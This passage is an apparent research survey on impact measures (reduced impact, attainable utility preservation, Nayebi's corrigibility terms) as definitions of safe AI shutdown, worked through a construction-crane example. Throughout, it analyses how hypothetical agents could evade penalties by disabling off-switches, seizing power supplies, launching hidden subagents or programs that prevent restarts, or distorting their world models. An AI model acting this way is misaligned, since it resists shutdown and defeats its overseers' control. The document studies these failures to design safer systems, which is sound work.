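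In the comments on *Reduced impact AI*, a reader raised a more extreme version of the problem. If the penalty depends on a single moment 50 years away, the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate the art, buildings and people of those decades, and replace the light that had already left Earth. He also liked the reader's suggestion of checking at more than one date, and proposed covering the whole interval between the dates. The reader then suggested that the AI might hide the Earth in comet dust, and Armstrong said he would have to think about it. The difficulty of restoring everything is a reasonable answer to an AI that tries to hide a conquest of the planet, but it doesn't help with the steel frame, which is easy to remove.

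The designers can instead start the comparison at the button press. Let π₀ be the plan of doing nothing from then on. For any plan π, define R(π) as the difference between the probabilities of future worlds under π and under π₀. Then R(π₀) = 0, and no plan can score lower, so the frame stays up. The agent also gains nothing by disabling whoever might restart it, since powering down gets the best possible score. This is an improvement on a U_S that rewards staying off.

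The result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means sending no more commands, and the crane needs commands to hold its load, then the beam falls in the baseline and lowering it gently counts as impact. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point about an AI driving on a motorway. So the press baseline leads to a halt, even where the site needs an abort.

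The penalty also discourages the agent from stopping whatever it started earlier. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong argued that an agent can't escape a penalty on the state of the world by building a subagent, provided the baseline doesn't change as the agent acts. That covers a subagent built after the shutdown button is pressed, but software released the week before is part of the baseline, so the agent would be penalized for switching it off. Adding "and stop all subagents" to the definition of doing nothing would bring back the question of what counts as a subagent.

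Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses another candidate, proposed by Kosoy in 2021 as a standard for performance, which is how well an agent would do if it always delegated to a human. The paper observes that work on side effects still often uses a world in which the agent takes no action. Delegation would suit shutdown better than inaction. If the baseline is what a crane operator would do if they took over when the shutdown button was pressed, lowering the beam has almost no impact, because the operator would lower it too. This requires a competent operator, and the agent has to predict what that person would do.

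### Chaotic effects

Weather amplifies tiny disturbances, so the switching of a transistor may determine whether a hurricane forms next year. If R counts every such difference, all actions get the maximum penalty, and the penalty no longer affects which one the AI chooses. Yudkowsky imagines an AI reasoning that it has already redirected every air molecule, so it may as well destroy a target with lightning.

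Armstrong and Levinstein count only the effects the AI can predict. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and as a result votes for Alice instead of Bob in a very close election, which Alice wins. The effect is large, but the impact penalty R stays small because the AI couldn't foresee it. Yudkowsky asks whether this would allow an AI to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Measuring impact with a coarse description of the world addresses much of that worry, since the AI can predict that more people will die without knowing who they will be.

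Reduced impact becomes a weaker definition of safe shutdown as AIs get better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues argue that a very capable agent will foresee detailed consequences of ordinary actions, and will then either refuse to act or, if the impact penalty has a lower weight, act with too little restraint. Armstrong had counted the refusal as a safety feature in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), because an AI that is cleverer than its designers expected becomes more likely to do nothing.

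With the press baseline, chaos makes every alternative to π₀ look worse. That is fine for an agent that only has to stop, since it can refuse to act, but it is a problem for an abort, where lowering the beam may be penalized as much as dropping it on purpose. With the baseline of a world without the AI, the objection applies in full. A year of construction has already changed the weather, so if R counts that change, powering down and every other option get the same maximum R. U_S is then the constant function that Yudkowsky ruled out.

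### Offsetting

An agent offsets when it cancels the effects of its own actions. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Lindner and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

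One reply is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the effects of earlier actions no longer count. This removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase indoors. Another reply keeps the older baseline but rewards the agent for as long as the task stays done, so the agent would lose reward by undoing it. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. They consider offsetting unsolved, but they offer a rule for distinguishing good offsetting from bad. The agent should undo what was only a means to the task, such as the open door, and keep what the task was for, such as the intact vase.

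With the press baseline, an agent that merely stops has nothing to offset. If the baseline is a world without the AI, demolishing the building counts as offsetting. Aborting the task requires the desirable kind of offsetting, and the rule of Lindner and colleagues helps identify it in some cases. The hanging beam and the scaffolding are means, and finished walls are the purpose of the task, but the half-built frame is neither. Owners who plan to hire another builder want to keep the frame, while owners who have given up on the project may want it gone, so no measure of the amount of change can determine whether the agent should leave it standing.

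### Freezing the world

An AI might also lower its penalty by controlling everything else. In Yudkowsky's examples, it edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, spreads across galaxies to keep them on their expected course, or sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI in control of the world could set their variables to any values it liked. But they argue that it would have to disturb some of the variables while gaining that control, and that with billions of them it would have to satisfy every constraint at once. This makes the strategy harder, but the AI would still have a reason to try it.

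Whether the motive survives at shutdown depends on how R handles chance. Yudkowsky's article considers an impact penalty proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of a plan and the outcome of doing nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a river is equally likely to be at 0, 5 or 10 metres next month, and that the agent treats the two outcomes as independent. If the agent does nothing, the expected distance is still about 4.4 metres, because two random draws usually differ. Damming the river to hold it at 5 metres reduces the expected distance to about 3.3, so an agent told only to minimise this penalty builds the dam, even with the press baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. Under their formula, doing nothing scores exactly 0 and the dam scores 2/3, because it raises the probability of a 5-metre river from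 1/3 to 1.

### Two AIs with the same job

Armstrong was also the first to notice a problem with backups. Two AIs share a task, and each will take over if the other fails to act. If either did nothing, the other would do almost the same work, so each concludes that its own impact is close to zero, even though together they may transform the world.

This difficulty remains when the agents are told to stop. Suppose the operators order a site's two building agents to stop, and each compares its options with a world in which it does nothing and the other keeps building. By that standard, continuing to build changes almost nothing, so R is almost the same whether an agent obeys or disobeys. An agent could also create this situation in advance by building its own backup under U_N.

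Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, though they call this a patch and not a principled solution. Such indifference can also let AIs do useful work together. To aim a laser at an asteroid, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each has a goal that counts only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI's output has little impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits. The method fails for robots that can see each other, as building agents on the same site can, because their behaviour is likely to become undefined. For shutdown, a simpler baseline is all the agents stopping together. The operators then need a complete list of the agents, including any backups they were never told about.

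### What the agent believes about its impact

R also depends on the agent's world model. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI that can modify itself might change the module that estimates its probabilities. An AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to share that commitment, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to distort the world model is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted world model lets the agent keep pursuing its goals in the real world while believing that its impact is low. An agent that only has to stop, and already scores 0 by doing so, has no such incentive. It can still power down while mistakenly believing that the beam is on the ground.

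Even an accurate model doesn't determine which differences count as large. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that finds its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone alive is trivial in comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to draw on what people care about, though it doesn't need a complete account of human values.

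Impact measures also have a practical limit. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing measures work only in relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require the state of the environment to be observable. The agent on the building site can't observe everything it has set in motion, and neither can the people who press the button.

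## Turner's attainable utility preservation as a definition of safe shutdown

An impact measure could avoid part of that difficulty by tracking what the agent is able to do instead of everything it has changed. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed this in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). He started from the intuition that a bad impact reduces our ability to achieve our goals, then broadened it to define impact as any change in that ability, up or down. Painting one car pink leaves almost every other goal as easy to reach, but filling the universe with pink cars uses up the materials for nearly all of them.

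The attainable utility of a goal is how well an agent could achieve that goal if it pursued it from now on. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing its attainable utilities. AUP would penalise seizing a power station even if the agent damaged nothing, because controlling the station would make nearly every goal easier to reach. Turner uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for humanity's, which would be much harder to model.

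### The penalty, with a worked example

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the measure a form that a simple agent can learn. For an action a in state s,

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The sum runs over a set of auxiliary goals, R₁ to R_N, each of which assigns rewards to states and actions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal Rᵢ after a, meaning the total reward the agent could expect if it took a and then pursued only Rᵢ. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ. The symbol ∅ is the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

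R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent uses the auxiliary goals only to calculate the penalty and never pursues them.

Suppose the agent on the building site has three auxiliary goals: stacking bricks, sweeping the floor and surveying the plot. With invented values, its options are:

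| Action | Stacking | Sweeping | Surveying | Penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Power down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Seize the power supply | 13 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 |

An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so attainable utility preservation penalizes powering down more than seizing the power supply. If U_S were simply the negative of this penalty, the agent would stay on and do nothing.

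The result changes if the operators are already cutting the power. Doing nothing now leads to shutdown, and the agent's attainable utilities fall to what it can achieve in its last moment, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seizing the power supply still gives 13, 7 and 6, so the penalty is 25 both before and after scaling. Powering down a moment early has a scaled penalty of 1. The agent does best by waiting for the operators to switch it off. Turner and colleagues intended the agent to accept shutdown but have no incentive to shut itself down. This suits a machine with an external switch, but not an agent that has to carry out the shutdown itself.

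Designers could add a reward R for being off, equal to the probability that the machine stays off. In the earlier example, this probability is 0.99 after a plain power-down and 0.9999 if the agent secures the power supply first. Ignoring discounting, a plain power-down is worth 0.99 − λ, securing the supply and then powering down is worth 0.9999 − 1.3λ, and staying on is worth 0. For any λ between 0.033 and 0.99, the agent powers down without securing the supply.

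But this only works if the agent is still on when it seizes the supply. Suppose its last action cuts its own power and also launches a program to guard the supply. All its attainable utilities fall to 0, as they do in a clean stop, so the scaled penalty is 1 either way. The agent launches the program for the extra 0.0099, whatever λ is. Turner argues that AUP passes Yudkowsky's test of an agent that can bring about any outcome in one action, because such an agent would do nothing. But that argument doesn't cover an agent rewarded for switching itself off.

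Turner leaves open how an agent should reason about being switched off and then on again. Counting what the agent could do after a restart doesn't solve the problem, because the scaled penalty for powering down then equals the probability p of staying off, and the total is p(1 − λ). If λ is below 1, the agent still prefers the guard, and if λ is above 1, it doesn't power down at all.

### The off-switch experiment

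Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where an agent could move in four directions or do nothing. In each world it had to avoid one side effect: pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters deducted 2 from its performance score, which the agent could not see. They generated 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial.

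The off-switch lay on the way to the goal. If the agent didn't disable it within two steps, the episode ended, so the right behaviour was to leave the switch alone and fail the task. The comparison methods were ordinary reinforcement learning, several altered versions of AUP, and relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*).

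| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with simulated inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without simulation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
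| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The version without simulation failed the off-switch test because it compares options before their delayed effects occur. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ = 0.996, as in the experiments. Disabling the switch at once gives an attainable utility of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch prevents a permanent shutdown. The full version simulates several steps of inaction after each option before comparing them, and by then the agent is off in one branch and on in the other.

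Penalising only losses of ability failed to stop the agent from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding shutdown is a gain in ability. Later designers have still used this variant. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with inaction and penalises only the negative effects. This is sensible for protecting the agent's surroundings, but it removes the penalty on gains, which had discouraged the agent from disabling its off-switch.

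Encouragingly, AUP passed with random auxiliary goals, and five were enough in the crate world. But the off-switch test only required the agent not to interfere. The episode ended at shutdown, and the agent had no operations under way and no other machines running.

Tests in larger environments have mostly concerned side effects. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind called AUP's results in SafeLife, a more complex grid world, encouraging, but said that researchers still lacked basic tests in realistic settings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has since adapted the penalty to language models by replacing attainable utilities, which are hard to compute, with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models. On a modified set of software repair tasks, these weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In text-based games, the method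 substantially reduced ethical violations without losing game reward.

### Stopping with a load in the air

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. A crane that needs commands to hold its beam is therefore as much of a problem for AUP as for the press baseline. Lowering the beam safely preserves abilities that the agent would otherwise lose, and this counts as impact. Penalising only losses would remove the penalty for lowering the beam, but the agent would still have no reason to lower it, and that version of AUP failed the off-switch test.

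Doing nothing would crash a self-driving car on a bend, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* similarly lets designers choose a baseline action for each state, such as deferring to a person or taking the action that does least harm by some known measure. The crane's default might be to lower the load and then stop. But designers who can specify such a default for every state have already written most of a safe shutdown procedure.

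Naiff and Goel consider comparing whole plans over a limited period instead of single steps. If the period starts before the crane lifts the beam, the baseline has the beam on the ground, and lowering it reduces the penalty. But a long period brings back the incentive to undo work that other people now depend on. Krakovna suggested restarting the comparison whenever the agent finishes a sub-task, but called this ad hoc and said there might be no elegant answer. In a comment on her post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), she wrote that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, and a safe stop needs that input.

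### What "shutdown-safe" requires

One of Turner's requirements for an impact measure is that it be "shutdown-safe", meaning that it should penalise plans that "would be high impact should the agent be disabled mid-execution". His example is juggling bombs, which is harmless only while the juggler keeps going.

AUP pursues this by simulating a long period of inaction after each step of a plan. In one of Turner's grid worlds, an agent had to cross the path of a moving dog, and it waited until it could cross without needing to move out of the dog's way afterwards. AUP therefore gives an agent a reason to prepare for shutdown during its ordinary work, which U_N may not do. For example, an agent operating a crane would prefer a hoist with an automatic brake, because the beam would stay up if the agent stopped. Requiring inaction to be safe after each step causes trouble for surgery, where stopping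 partway through is dangerous even if the completed plan is safe. Turner lists as an open question whether a measure could allow such plans and remain shutdown-safe.

The requirement applies to plans made before a shutdown, so it doesn't replace U_S. It also assumes an account of what being disabled involves, which is part of what U_S was meant to supply. Turner treats shutdown as similar to standby because the agent exerts no influence on the world in either state. He acknowledges that operations already under way don't necessarily stop when the agent does, and asks whether an impact measure should require them to. A program that runs the crane overnight would therefore keep running after a shutdown that meets his definition.

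AUP leaves a further gap because it measures the agent's abilities, so the futures it protects are the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Switching off the grid controller whose engineers have forgotten the manual procedures causes a blackout, but if the controller could restore supply as soon as it resumed, its attainable utilities might hardly change. Carey and Everitt hoped that AUP could promote caution, but here that would require auxiliary goals that reflect what the engineers can do without the controller.

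### Evading the penalty through a subagent

Armstrong used the same feature of AUP to argue that an agent can evade the penalty. The penalty limits what the agent itself can do, so the agent may build a subagent that it doesn't control and let the subagent gather power. Naiff and Goel summarise the argument as showing that this gets around a rule against increasing the agent's abilities, but not a rule against reducing them. The agent could also evade the penalty by persuading a person to do the work. Turner had claimed in 2018 that creating a powerful successor has about as much impact as being one. That is plausible if the agent can command the successor or has to compete with it for resources, but Armstrong's agent does neither with its subagent.

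In the discussion of Turner's requirements, a reader described a subagent whose job is to hide its effects from the measure. The subagent would take over the universe while replacing any resources the parent would miss and helping with any goal it had obstructed. Turner answered that such a large operation would change what an arbitrary agent could achieve. The reader replied that the subagent would cancel those changes too.

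Turner also relied on a second check, intent verification, which penalises actions that don't make the agent's main goal more attainable than inaction would. If an agent making paperclips builds a subagent only to cancel its own effects, the check penalises this because it doesn't help make paperclips. At shutdown this check is much less useful. If the agent's goal is to stay off, building a subagent that prevents restarts serves that goal and passes. If the agent has no goal, every action except the no-op fails, including lowering the beam.

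### Whether a stopping agent has to be useful

Krakovna credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with a more general objection. Shah argued to Turner that any impact measure depends on human values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or stops the AI from doing anything useful. Krakovna largely agrees about the dependence on values. She cites Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, where the loss matters only if somebody cared about that particular water. She thinks designers could build such preferences into the measure, for example by giving some goals more weight.

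To illustrate how an impact penalty could make an agent useless, Shah imagined one whose utility can't exceed 1 and is 0 if it does nothing. Its penalty is 2 for every course of action except doing nothing, so it never acts. Turner replied that nobody had found a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue with low impact, and that AUP ruled out only certain methods. He also asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact.

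If an agent only has to halt, its goal doesn't need to allow useful work. Shah's deliberately bad penalty would work well as U_S if inaction is safe and the operators can cut the power themselves, and it doesn't require auxiliary goals or depend on human values. But it would be unsuitable for an abort that requires useful work, such as lowering a beam or cooling a reactor. A measure that permits this work while forbidding other interference has to distinguish between the two, so it depends on what people care about.

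### Nayebi's separate terms for obedience and impact

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives low impact a narrower role. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off-switch works.
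3. Truthfulness.
4. Low impact, measured by a version of AUP.
5. The task.

Since obedience outweighs low impact, the agent can't refuse to shut down on the grounds that its shutdown would have a large impact. This fixes a serious defect of AUP used alone.

Nayebi adapts the penalty to an agent that can't observe everything:

BeliefAUP = (1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|.

Each of the k auxiliary utilities uᵢ scores the state S between 0 and 1. E_b is the expected score given what the agent believes about the present state, and E_b′ is the expected score after its action and the human's reply. The formula uses the present as its baseline because Nayebi stipulates that inaction leaves the world unchanged. A falling beam would then count as impact if it changed one of the auxiliary scores, but so would changes the agent didn't cause.

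In Nayebi's model, "off" is an absorbing state, which the system can never leave. This state has a reward of 0 forever in his proof that simpler reward schemes fail, and a utility of u_o at each step in the model with many steps. A designer could give u_o a low value to represent a blackout, but the model includes no events after shutdown, such as a beam falling or an operator taking over.

Subagents have to meet the same conditions as their parent, so Nayebi has each new one inherit the five terms. His proof that people benefit from the agent also assumes Carey and Everitt's caution, which here means that the expected value of u_o is at least 0. The framework therefore gives an agent reasons to obey a shutdown order and preserve the switch, but it assumes the resulting shutdown is safe. Nayebi describes extending the low-impact term to robotic control as ongoing work.
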